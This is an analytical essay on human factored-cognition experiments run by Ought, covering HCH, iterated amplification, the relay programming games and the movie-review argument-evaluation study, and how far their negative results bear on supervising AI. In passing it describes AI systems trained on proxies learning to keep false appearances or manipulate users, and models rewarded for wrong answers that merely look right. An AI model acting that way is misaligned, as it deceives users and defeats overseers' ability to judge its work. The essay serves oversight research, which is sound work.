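# The value of negative results from human factored-cognition experiments

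## HCH, factored cognition and why they were tested on people

Factored cognition means doing a complex thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks and giving each one to someone who sees little or nothing of the rest. Ought, a research non-profit, tested this on human volunteers between about 2018 and 2020, and other groups later ran related experiments. The interest came from AI safety, where several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors assume that hard thinking can be split up this way. The main one is HCH, an idealised arrangement that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. Most of the experiments went badly or gave unclear results, and how much that matters for AI oversight depends on what the volunteers were meant to represent.

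### The oversight problem

Training a machine-learning system to do a task requires a training signal, such as labels, demonstrations or scores. For Go, a program can compute the signal. For driving, a person can judge whether the car drove well. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described tasks "beyond human scale", where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do such a task, or take in enough of the work to judge how well someone else did it.

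A machine could in principle be trained on how its plans turn out, but a new transit system might take ten years to yield one data point. Users' reported satisfaction is quicker to measure, but a machine trained hard on a proxy like that may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. So a person has to judge work that they could not do and cannot fully check, well enough for a machine to learn from their judgments.

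### HCH

In Christiano's proposal, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is then consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that contains itself because the definition does.

A small tree makes this concrete. It is a cut-down version of an example that Christiano and his co-authors worked out in an appendix:

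- Which of these two transit designs is better for the city?
  - Which design is more useful?
    - Which groups of users does each design serve well or badly?
    - How often will each system be out of service?
  - Which design costs less overall?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
    - How do maintenance costs compare over time?
  - What could go wrong with each design?

Each question goes to a separate copy of the same person. The copy at the top reads three short answers and does not estimate any construction costs herself. She uses her values when she weighs the answers, because she has to decide which risks she will tolerate and how much money a shorter wait is worth. The copy who looks up comparable projects works only on that question.

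Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies also get 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers come back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, and each of those has another 100, the tree holds just over a million people (1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000). Together they put in about 250,000 hours of thought, with each person thinking for at most 15 minutes.

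### Iterated amplification

Nobody could hire enough people to fill that tree, so iterated amplification trains a single model to give roughly the answers the tree would give. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version, imitative amplification, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to M.

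At the start M answers at random and can't help H, so Amp(M) is equivalent to H working alone. M learns to copy H's simple answers. H can then handle somewhat harder questions by splitting them into simple ones and passing those to copies of M. M learns these better answers too, which improves Amp(M) again. With perfect training, M would match H alone after the first round, H with one layer of human assistants after the second, and a tree of *n* layers after *n* rounds. If M ever stops changing, then M = Amp(M), which is the definition of HCH.

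The trained model does not have to reason in tree-shaped steps. The tree only generates training data, and Christiano and colleagues expected the model to find its own way to the answers, possibly a quite different one. This matters for interpreting the human experiments, because a decomposition can be very inefficient and still be useful for training. Each round only requires H with several copies of M to do better than one copy of M. Ten copies that together perform 10% better than one would still provide a usable training signal.

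Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five toy problems, and it worked. One problem was to apply a permutation σ of 64 elements *k* times to an element *x*. Because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), a question about 2*k* steps can be split into two questions about *k* steps. Across the five tasks, the model learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposer, depending on the task, while the direct method needed tens of millions of examples. But the "human" in these tests was a hand-written program, and they said explicitly that the results did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which was the question Ought was working on.

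### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Ought stated the assumption loosely as the Factored Cognition Hypothesis: people can recursively split any cognitive task into self-contained sub-tasks that a human can solve in ten minutes. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) asked a weaker question, whether people can solve complex cognitive tasks through sub-tasks that are self-contained, interpretable and easier than the original. A single counterexample would refute Ought's version, but the weaker one is much harder to test because "easier" can mean many things.

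Most of the difficulty comes from requiring each sub-task to be "self-contained", which means that someone can solve it without knowing the wider task. Goldhaber and Evans write that when the task is a hard physics problem, the person working on a sub-task need not have seen the problem, or even know that it concerns physics. Ordinary division of labour is much less strict. An engineer who designs a battery for an electric car knows about the car and can ask colleagues about it.

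In the tree, whoever asks a question has to include everything the answerer will need. For example, someone asked "What did comparable projects cost to build?" needs to know whether "comparable" means a tunnel or a surface line, and a dense old city or a new suburb. The asker has to know which of those details matter, and so must already understand part of the problem they are handing over.

The rule is this strict partly because nobody can see the whole of a task that is beyond human scale. Ought also wanted to turn thinking into something a model could learn from, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. A short time limit keeps workers from building up an understanding that isn't recorded.

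People who follow simple rules in a tree can carry out any algorithm if the tree is large enough, but perhaps nobody in the tree can come up with the right algorithm in ten minutes. For example, a student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved dozens of easier ones and picked up concepts along the way, many of which she couldn't put into words. To solve the same exercise, the tree has to rebuild all of this knowledge explicitly, on paper, from the work of people who have never read the book.

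The human experiments provide evidence about whether a tree of careful people could be capable enough. Even if they clearly succeeded, someone would still need a way to train a model on the tree's work, and the experiments provide almost no evidence about whether that model would stay faithful to the tree. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, described factored cognition as a research question that is relevant to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) but is not itself an approach to alignment.

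### Producing answers and judging them

So far the tree has produced answers, which is factored generation. In factored evaluation, the group splits up the work of judging an existing answer, perhaps from an expert or an AI system that nobody fully trusts. For the transit question, workers doing factored generation work out from scratch which design is better. In factored evaluation, they start with a consultant's recommendation and its long justification, and each worker checks one step without reading the other steps.

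Stuhlmüller matched factored generation to amplification with imitation learning, where the model copies the answers that the tree produces. He matched factored evaluation to amplification with reinforcement learning, where the model proposes answers, the tree scores them, and the model learns to propose answers that score higher. Ought started with generation and then switched to evaluation. Looking back on an early talk, Stuhlmüller said he would now explain the scheme in terms of reinforcement learning, because imitation is easier to explain but probably would not be competitive in the end. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would use the amplified human as a source of reward.

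The tree can either produce answers for a model to imitate or evaluate answers that the model proposes. A model that imitates the tree can at best match it, whereas a model that the tree rewards can find answers that nobody in the tree would have thought of, provided the tree recognises them as good. But a tree that fails at producing answers only gives a poor answer, while one that fails at evaluating them rewards a wrong answer that looks right, and training then pushes the model to find more such answers.

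### People in place of models

Before 2020 no model could do the sub-tasks. The models that Christiano and his co-authors trained read short strings of symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30, which are far simpler than a question about maintenance costs. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called machine learning "too primitive" for many interesting tasks and proposed that people play the models' parts. Its main subject was debate, a method related to iterated amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less informed human judge, but in the proposed experiments the debaters would also be human. This adapts the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the machine, though here nobody hides the substitution. The paper cited Ought as already doing this kind of work for amplification, with teams who broke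 up questions and reassembled the answers.

Better models would not have removed the need for such tests. At every node of HCH, a person decides what to ask and what to make of the replies. If careful people can't do this well, a better model will only copy their failure more accurately. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raised a similar worry about debate. It guessed that debate would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the errors of judges below it, and nobody knew whether people were above the threshold.

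Still, a few dozen volunteers make a poor model of HCH. The most obvious difference is size. The volunteers in Ought's relay programming experiment worked a total of 48 hours, compared with the quarter of a million hours in the three-layer tree above. Some strategies only make sense in a large tree. For example, a person with a huge number of helpers, unlike a person with five, can have half of them work out how best to split the question before anyone tries to answer it.

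HCH could also use a protocol that people had refined over years, while volunteers mostly start without practice. Goldhaber and Evans limited their main conclusion to inexperienced players for this reason. Stuhlmüller said that Ought's early experiments changed a lot from week to week, and that their purpose was to get feedback on the set-up rather than to gather data on the question itself.

The workers in HCH are copies of one person, who knows how a copy of herself will read a question, while human volunteers differ in skill and vocabulary and misread each other. Christiano and colleagues added that copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting incentives, and can work one after another on problems that don't split into parallel parts. People disagree about how far these differences excuse a poor result from a human group.

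These omissions all make the volunteers look worse than HCH would, but at least one other makes them look better. In a small experiment, people split up problems of a kind they more or less understand. Stuhlmüller admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his own examples, which included rough numerical estimates. For problems far beyond the person in charge, the people in the tree would in effect have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with new concepts. He thought this was harder to get right, and a group that does well in a small experiment has not yet tried it.

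### What counts as a negative result

Researchers call different kinds of findings "negative". Sometimes the method failed, meaning that the group didn't reach the right answer or accepted a wrong one. This happened to most of the relay teams, who solved four of the 40 problems they started.

In other cases, people did about as well with the method as without it. A finding like this needs a fair comparison and enough trials to detect a gain of the size that matters. Iterated amplification can work with only a slight gain in each round, which a small study will easily miss.

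The Factored Cognition Hypothesis is harder to refute than to support because, under its strong version, every task has some workable decomposition. A failed trial shows that particular people, with particular software and a set amount of time, did not find one. How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how well they searched. When a reader asked Goldhaber what the relay experiment had taught him about the larger question, he replied that it hadn't been particularly informative, because he couldn't tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. A failure could be strong evidence if the experimenters had first ruled out such explanations by using practised players, working tools and problems that the same players could solve on their own.

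## The relay programming experiment

Ought ran its relay games from September to November 2018, and they were among its first experiments with groups of volunteers. Ought (2018) gave the main numbers in a progress update on the last day of that year. Goldhaber and Evans didn't publish their write-up on the forum LessWrong until July 2020, so the result can easily seem newer than it is.

The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper, who thought Christiano's proposals could be turned into a game. A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to write an email to the second player. New players continue this way until someone has the answer. Shlegeris imagined that they would keep a stack of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might only think of three approaches and add a task to investigate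 each one, followed by a task to read the three summaries and pursue the best approach.

### The set-up

Goldhaber built a small web app for the game. A player picked a problem from a dashboard and got ten minutes to work on it, with a shared Google document for notes and an editor that ran code in the browser. The next player in the chain took over both, with whatever earlier players had left in them.

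The time limit was Relay's only constraint. Mosaic, Ought's other app, made people work in a tree of questions and sub-questions. Ought wanted to use Relay to find out what strategies people would come up with if the software didn't impose one.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. One of the easier ones asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are about 190 million ways, so a program that lists them one by one is slow, but there is a shortcut. Let w(n, m) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers no larger than m. Each such sum either contains an m or it doesn't. If it does, removing that m leaves a sum for n − m, and if it doesn't, every part is at most m − 1. So

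w(n, m) = w(n − m, m) + w(n, m − 1)

and a few lines of code can then compute w(100, 99), which is the answer.

A player who finds this formula just before the ten minutes run out can ask the next player to write a function that computes it. The next player can do this without knowing what w counts or why anyone wants the formula, so it is the kind of self-contained sub-task that the Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires. It is much less obvious how to delegate part of the work of *finding* the formula.

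Project Euler checks answers automatically, so nobody at Ought had to judge whether a team had succeeded. The check was of limited use to the players because it didn't show where the mistake was in a rejected answer.

Goldhaber and Evans thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of these problems. They expected the relay to be substantially slower.

### Four problems out of 40

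The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Ought had earlier reported 98 sign-ups, 281 attempts totaling about 47 hours, and the same number of solutions. The app was still open to new players at the end of December, so a few late sessions may explain the difference.

The volunteers solved four of the 40 problems, but the simplest explanation for many of the 36 failures is that they stopped working on them. The 281 attempts average seven per problem, or 70 minutes, which is within the range that one person would have needed. Two problems, Pandigital Step Numbers and Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, took up about 67 of the attempts, which leaves an average of 56 minutes for each of the other 38. Fifteen problems had at most four attempts. A good programmer who worked alone through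 the same list and gave up on each problem after 56 minutes would also have left many of them unsolved.

Some of the puzzles that count as unsolved were close to being solved. Thirteen attempts on A Scoop of Blancmange, which asks for an area to eight decimal places, produced an answer that was off by one in the last digit. Seven people made significant progress on Empty Chairs, a math-heavy puzzle, by improving one another's solutions.

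Goldhaber and Evans published a table for ten of the 40 problems that compares the time spent in the relay with an estimate of the time one person would need. The four solved problems took about 1.1 to 2.3 times as long as the solo estimate. Taken alone, these figures suggest that passing work between strangers every ten minutes adds surprisingly little time.

The results were very different for the unsolved problems. Players spent 410 minutes on Pandigital Step Numbers, against a solo estimate of 80, and 260 minutes on Prime Triples, against an estimate of 35. Since neither chain finished, the ratios of 5.1 and 7.4 are only lower bounds. Each chain might have needed one more player or a hundred more, or might never have solved its problem.

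The average slowdown over solved problems leaves out the problems where relay did worst. Suppose one person could solve each of ten problems in 40 minutes, and the relay would take 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 times as long on nine of them and never solve the tenth. If the volunteers stop after 90 minutes on each problem, they solve only the first four. The average slowdown on those four is about 1.7, while the median over all ten is 4.5. The less time volunteers give, the better relay looks by this measure, because only the quickest chains finish.

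The four finished chains are probably biased towards problems that suit relay. Most of the unsolved problems can't correct for this, because their chains were too short to give a useful bound on the slowdown. If three players spend a total of half an hour on a problem that would take one person an hour, and don't solve it, that shows only that the slowdown is greater than 0.5. Only a handful of unfinished chains were long enough to help. The solo times were also rough estimates. If one was too high by a factor of two, a slowdown calculated as 1.1 was really 2.2.

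HCH can tolerate a large slowdown, but it can't work if progress stops no matter how many people join. The reasons the long chains stalled are therefore more useful than the averages.

### Why chains stalled

Every player after the first had to find out what had already happened. Suppose this takes r of the ten minutes, and that the player spends the rest on work that someone working alone would also have had to do. A problem that takes one person T minutes then takes the relay

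T × 10 / (10 − r)

minutes. If r is 5 the relay takes twice as long, and if r is 8 it takes five times as long. If r is 10 it never finishes. This is a crude model, since it ignores mistakes, repeated work and the time players need to write notes. On the model, slowdowns of 1.1 to 2.3 correspond to between one and six minutes of catching up per turn. But r tends to grow, because each player leaves more for the next one to read, and so a chain can start well and then stall. At that point more players don't help unless some of them shorten the notes.

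One player described something like this in a comment on the write-up. On some problems they quickly understood the question and could follow the solution so far. On others they opened a ten-page document about everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. A few times they spent the full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes, with no time left even to rephrase anything for the next person.

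The notes on Prime Triples had become messy by the middle of the chain, and some players spent their turns tidying them and writing out next steps. This may well have been the best use of those turns, but it also helps explain why a 35-minute problem took more than four hours.

The 41 players on Pandigital Step Numbers, the longest chain, had a different problem. The puzzle asks how many numbers below 10⁴⁰ contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighbouring digits that always differ by one. There are far too many candidates to check one at a time, but a program can build numbers up digit by digit and keep a bitmask, here a row of ten true-or-false entries for the digits that have appeared so far. One line of the players' code set the entry for a number's first digit to "false", as if that digit had not appeared.

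The effect is easier to see in a smaller version of the puzzle that uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2. The only three-digit number that qualifies is 210. A program with this bug would start with the 2, mark it as missing, reject 210 at the end because the 2 was still marked as missing, and report a total of zero. In the full puzzle, the same mistake rejects some valid numbers and keeps others, so the program reports a large total that is wrong but looks plausible.

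The bug survived to the last player. Goldhaber and Evans thought it probably contributed to the failure, and that ten minutes was too short to find it in a program of that size and complexity. People who work alone also write bugs, but they remember which parts they rushed and what each line was supposed to do. Ought noted that players could not be confident in strangers' code, and that earlier players did sometimes introduce bugs. But a player who distrusted the code could have spent a whole turn rereading it and still found nothing. It was therefore reasonable for each player to trust the code and try to add something, even though the bug would remain as long as everyone did so.

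Ought pointed to two more difficulties that have little to do with whether problems can be split up. First, some players could not have solved these puzzles alone with unlimited time, so a chain may have failed because too few of its players were good at this kind of mathematics. Second, people have to learn how to play relay. Players who try to get as far as possible in ten minutes often leave a mess, and people usually needed several attempts to get used to making a small contribution that put the next player in a better position. With 281 attempts and 98 sign-ups, the average was fewer than three attempts each. A small group of regulars did much of the work, so the typical volunteer played even less and probably left before learning the game.

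### What the players came up with

In early rounds, players began to label their notes without being told to. They put tags in square brackets and struck through text that no longer mattered, so that newcomers could decide what to read. In the rough model above, the labels keep r down while the document grows.

Players also wrote summaries of next steps. Ought recommended keeping a list that separates tasks someone can start immediately from those that still need to be made more concrete. It also recommended using part of each turn to restate the problem more simply and organise the material for the next player. When a reader suggested that every few turns one player should only organise, the player with the ten-page document replied that people had written the same idea in at least one of the shared documents during the games.

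That player made the most progress when someone had left a definite task. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes to write and required no understanding of the larger problem. But the player added that the work couldn't always be split this way. Finding a bug, for example, often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

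Ought's list of tactics also included writing tests for the parts of a solution, which might have saved the chain on Pandigital Step Numbers. Someone who checked the program's output for the three-digit version against a hand count would have noticed within minutes that 210 was missing. Tests also partly solve the problem of trust, because a player can rerun a stranger's test much faster than they can reread the stranger's code.

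Goldhaber said that watching the games had taught him mainly about software and the design of strategies. He wanted players to be able to hide most of a document and show the next person only the part they needed. He also came to think that anyone who splits a problem should first decide what each part will return. For example, the primality test takes a number and returns yes or no, so the person who writes it can ignore the rest of the problem.

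It is hard to say how much these tactics helped, because no one compared chains that used them with chains that didn't. Ought called them reasonable ideas but did not think it had learned anything substantial about which ways to decompose problems were most promising. The tactics are better evidence about why chains failed, since the players invented most of them to cope with the notes and with one another's mistakes.

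### What Goldhaber and Evans concluded

The experimenters' main conclusion was that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient for solving Project Euler problems than the usual way of working. They wrote "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison. In the summary at the top of their post, they state without this qualifier that relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but the evidence supports the more careful version.

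A proper comparison would have needed the same programmers to solve similar problems alone, with a fixed amount of time for every problem so that short chains didn't distort the results. Groups in which each player got ten minutes and no notes would also have been useful. If those groups had solved as many problems as the relay teams, the notes would have added nothing, and each success would have come from one strong player. The games as played can't fully rule this out. The clearest evidence against it is a puzzle called Prize Strings, where the players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer in three attempts.

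Ought did not set out to make such a comparison. It called its experiments "exploratory" in December 2018, well before outsiders were arguing about the relay results, so it didn't invent the label in reply to critics. But the label appeared in the same update as the results, so we can't tell from it how Ought would have described the games if the teams had solved 30 problems.

Relay also differs from HCH in its structure. Players worked one after another, and each could see the original problem and everything earlier players had written. Relay is easier than a tree in that nobody has to write a question that makes sense without its context. But it is also harder, because all the work passes through one document and one program, and a mistake in either reaches every later player. A tree could give the same sub-task to several people and compare their answers. Goldhaber and Evans said their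 set-up would be less relevant if tree-structured decomposition turned out to be important.

### Later retellings

The best-known hostile account comes from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who used the games in 2022 to argue that people are bad at splitting up problems. He wrote that each player had five minutes, though he wasn't sure of the figure. He passed on a participant's story that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that the humans "utterly failed" to factor the problems well, and said the story basically matched the official write-up.

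Wentworth's recollection partly matches the other evidence. The complaint about catching up agrees with the other player's account and with what Goldhaber and Evans wrote about messy notes. But players had ten minutes, twice as long as Wentworth remembered. When reading the notes takes five minutes or more, ten minutes allows some progress where five would allow none. "Utterly failed" is also too strong for games in which teams solved four problems and came within one digit of solving a fifth. Progress on Prize Strings and Empty Chairs was clearly cumulative.

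Goldhaber and Evans don't mention a player who kept solving problems alone. The story may still be true, because Wentworth heard it from someone who took part, and the uneven skill that Ought reported makes it believable. If one player did solve some of the four solved problems alone, those solutions don't count as successes for decomposition, and the real result is fewer than four out of 40.

Wentworth's dates are also wrong. He recalled hearing from Christiano in the summer of 2019 about an upcoming Ought experiment and expecting it to fail. But the relay games had ended more than six months earlier, and their results were already public. He may have been thinking of later experiments, or he may not have known that the relay games were over. Either way, his forecast was not an advance prediction about relay, unlike that of Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who wrote down his doubts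 before anyone had played.

By that summer Ought had changed direction. At the end of 2018 it had said it was moving to games with fixed teams, so that players could gain experience and get to know each other's work. But Goldhaber and Evans reported no results from such teams and wrote that Ought had decided not to continue with relay for now. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), it switched to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because the experiments on producing answers had needed extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity.

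## The movie-review experiment on judging arguments step by step

While volunteers passed Project Euler puzzles from one person to the next in Relay, another group split questions into a tree of sub-questions, as the people in HCH would. They used Mosaic, a web app that Ought (2018) had released as an open-source prototype by July of that year. Each worker sees a workspace with one question, which they can answer or split into sub-questions for other people to work on in their own workspaces. They can also pass on a pointer, a link to text that the next person opens only if they need it.

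### From answering questions to judging answers

In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they started. The relay chains that finished had taken at most 2.3 times the solo estimate, but relay players could read the original problem and everyone's notes.

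Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with a bit more practice and more time per question. Overall, factored cognition seemed to Ought "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hard part. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting the text that went in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters. The participants were also unusual because, as Stuhlmüller confirmed, people in the early experiments knew the research behind them. He said that Ought planned to use contractors for longer experiments.

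To save time, Ought added "oracles", who had the full background and no time limit. They answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works, and left the more informative branches to the other participants. Someone then had to decide which branches those were. Ought considered giving this choice to an adversary, who would win by finding a branch where decomposition fails. It realised that this was close to factored evaluation, and switched to factored evaluation in March 2019.

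Ought gave other reasons for the switch. If an expert, or a model trained in the ordinary way, can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding the answer from small pieces. A judgment that one answer is better than another can also be used directly as a reward in training, whereas a demonstration shows a model one good answer but not how much worse a near miss would be. Finally, checking is often easier than solving. Ought's example was Sudoku, which favors the claim because anyone can check a finished Sudoku row by row against fixed rules, and open-ended questions have no such rules.

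The first evaluation game used album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about what the reviewer thought of the album. Both experts could read the whole review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters of it. The dishonest expert tried to make a wrong answer sound plausible, but neither expert could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a different judge chose between the experts' two replies.

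Ought published no figures for how often the honest expert won, and said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for 42 sub-questions, and after more than two months the question at the top of the tree still had no answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on one branch to explore and conceded the rest to each other.

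Ought had also hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Many of the strategies players found depended on the game's rules or on how Pitchfork reviews are written. One of the more general ideas came from William Saunders, a research intern at Ought, who suggested making the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format at the start and then checking its parts. The next experiment took much the same form.

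### How a claim goes through the tree

Ought (2020) described this experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a random film review by Roger Ebert or another critic on his website. The expert then wrote a claim about the review that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. Either way, they built the best argument they could for the claim, using subclaims and short quotes. A second expert read the review and picked out quotes that undermined the argument.

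One false claim concerned a film that China had banned. In a slightly simplified form, the argument went like this:

- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement has spread around the world despite the ban.
  - The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
  - The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
  - The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
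  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This argument has five steps. For the top step, judges saw the main claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. For each of the other steps, judges saw one subclaim with its supporting quotes and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. No judge saw the review itself. At least four people judged each step, and each gave a probability.

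Ought combined these estimates using two settings, a percentile and a threshold. Suppose five judges give a step 40%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 25th percentile is 55%, so the step passes if the threshold is 50%. Under the weakest-link rule, the whole claim counts as true only if every step passes, so a single step at 45% would make the claim fail even if the other four steps were at 95%.

With these settings, all five steps of the argument about the banned film passed, and the false claim counted as true. The reviewer was excited that the film's *artistic* treatment of history was reaching people. The subclaims establish that the reviewer cared about the film's politics and was pleased that it was spreading, but none connects the two. The second expert could see this gap but couldn't point it out, because every rebuttal had to be a quote and no sentence in the review exposed it.

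The weakest-link rule reflects Ought's choice to prioritize precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) over recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept). This order makes sense if the judgments will be used to train a model, because accepting a bad answer then does more harm than rejecting a good one.

### Accuracy at three depths

Ought built arguments for 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. To measure what the argument added, Ought also showed the same claims to other judges in simpler forms. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw supporting and rebutting quotes, and depth 2 added the layer of subclaims. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the three versions, including 1,552 for the 207 steps at depth 2.

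Judges at depth 0 had no useful hunches about the films. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51. The main results were:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
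| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The rows for depths 0 and 1 each total 51 claims, although Ought wrote that it restricted the analysis to 49. This matters a little because there are so few claims. Depending on how depth 1 did on the two extra claims, its accuracy on the same 49 could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.67, and depth 2 would lead by one to three claims.

That lead is too small to mean much. The standard error of an accuracy of 0.69 on 49 claims is

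√(0.69 × 0.31 / 49) ≈ 0.066

and so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.82. For depth 1 the interval is 0.52 to 0.78. If the two sets of results were independent, the interval for the difference would run from 14 percentage points in favour of depth 1 to 23 points in favour of depth 2. Both depths used the same reviews, so a test that compared them claim by claim would be more sensitive, but Ought agreed that its results didn't show whether the two differed significantly. Even the gap between depth 2 and depth 0 isn't clearly different from zero when measured by accuracy alone, since a rule that rejected every claim would already score about 0.51.

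These intervals are also too favorable to the method, because they are calculated as if Ought had fixed its settings in advance. Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. At depth 0, where judges had seen no evidence, the chosen setting accepted only two claims. Both happened to be true, so precision was 1.0.

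Still, the depth-0 result suggests how much the search could achieve by luck. When the judges had nothing to go on, the search reached a recall of only 0.08, compared with 0.36 and 0.42 when they had quotes. At depth 2, ten of the eleven accepted claims were true. If the setting had been fixed beforehand, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about once in 570 tries. The evidence is weaker than that because the setting was chosen by searching, but the judges were probably picking up something real about the arguments.

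### Other settings

How well the method seems to work at depth 2 depends heavily on how the judgments are combined. Ought published the rates for three other settings, from which it is possible to work out the counts:

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.67 |
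| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.55 |

The first row is the setting that Ought fitted. The third row looks like a natural choice for someone who hadn't seen the data, and it accepts eight false claims and 12 true ones. (Ought lists nine false claims in its discussion of errors at this setting, which doesn't quite match its published rates.) Ought had picked a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but decided that the set-up had changed too much for the comparison to be useful.

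The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is almost exactly the lowest one, so the two best settings let any single judge reject an argument. An argument at depth 2 had about 32 judgments on average, and in the first row it failed if roughly any one of them was below 23%. This explains why so few claims passed. It also suggests why the ones that did were mostly true. The judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps with false claims. A judge who strongly disagreed may therefore well have noticed a real problem.

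With a veto, an argument could fail because more people had judged it. Some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more, and each extra judgment was another chance for someone to reject the claim. Ought did not control the number of judgments per step, so part of the result at the best settings may come from how it happened to assign the work.

The judges' estimates for the same step also varied widely. Ought had expected to need several opinions per step, but only to smooth out occasional mistakes. It called the method "brittle", even for arguments of one to five steps. The steps may have been hard to judge, or the judges may have understood the question differently. Ought suspected that the task wasn't clear enough.

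### Why the judges made mistakes

At the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, Ought counted nine false claims that the judges accepted and 12 true claims that they rejected. It listed the causes of the error for each argument, and most arguments had several.

Many of the mistakes have little to do with decomposition. Three of the nine accepted claims weren't necessarily false, and five of the 12 rejected ones weren't clearly true, so in eight of the 21 errors the answer key may have been wrong rather than the judges. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. For example, some experts wrote subclaims more specific than the quotes could support. Checking the claims and arguments more carefully before the judging would have removed many of these errors.

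The judges' most common mistake with false claims was to overlook missing evidence, which happened in eight of the nine cases, including the argument about the banned film. The rule that rebuttals had to be quotes was partly responsible, since a quote can contradict a claim but can't easily show that nothing supports it. If the second expert had been allowed to write "none of these subclaims says what the reviewer was glad about", a judge could have checked this in seconds.

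Eight of the nine also had steps that were still too complicated. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording or decide how a rebuttal affected the evidence, whereas steps in factored cognition are supposed to be simple. Some of these steps could clearly be smaller. For the banned film, one judge could have looked only for a subclaim that mentions both the reviewer's pleasure and the political statement, and would have found none. But somebody has to realise that this is the right thing to look for. In this experiment, people who had read the entire review did that, but nobody could read everything for a task beyond human scale.

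Other errors came from quotes that meant something different in context. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". Both come from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's review of *The East* (2013), where the "kids" are adults, and the first quote is a cliché about activists that he accuses the film of falling back on. Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. Given only the quote q, the claim S looks likely, and given the full text t it doesn't:

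P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

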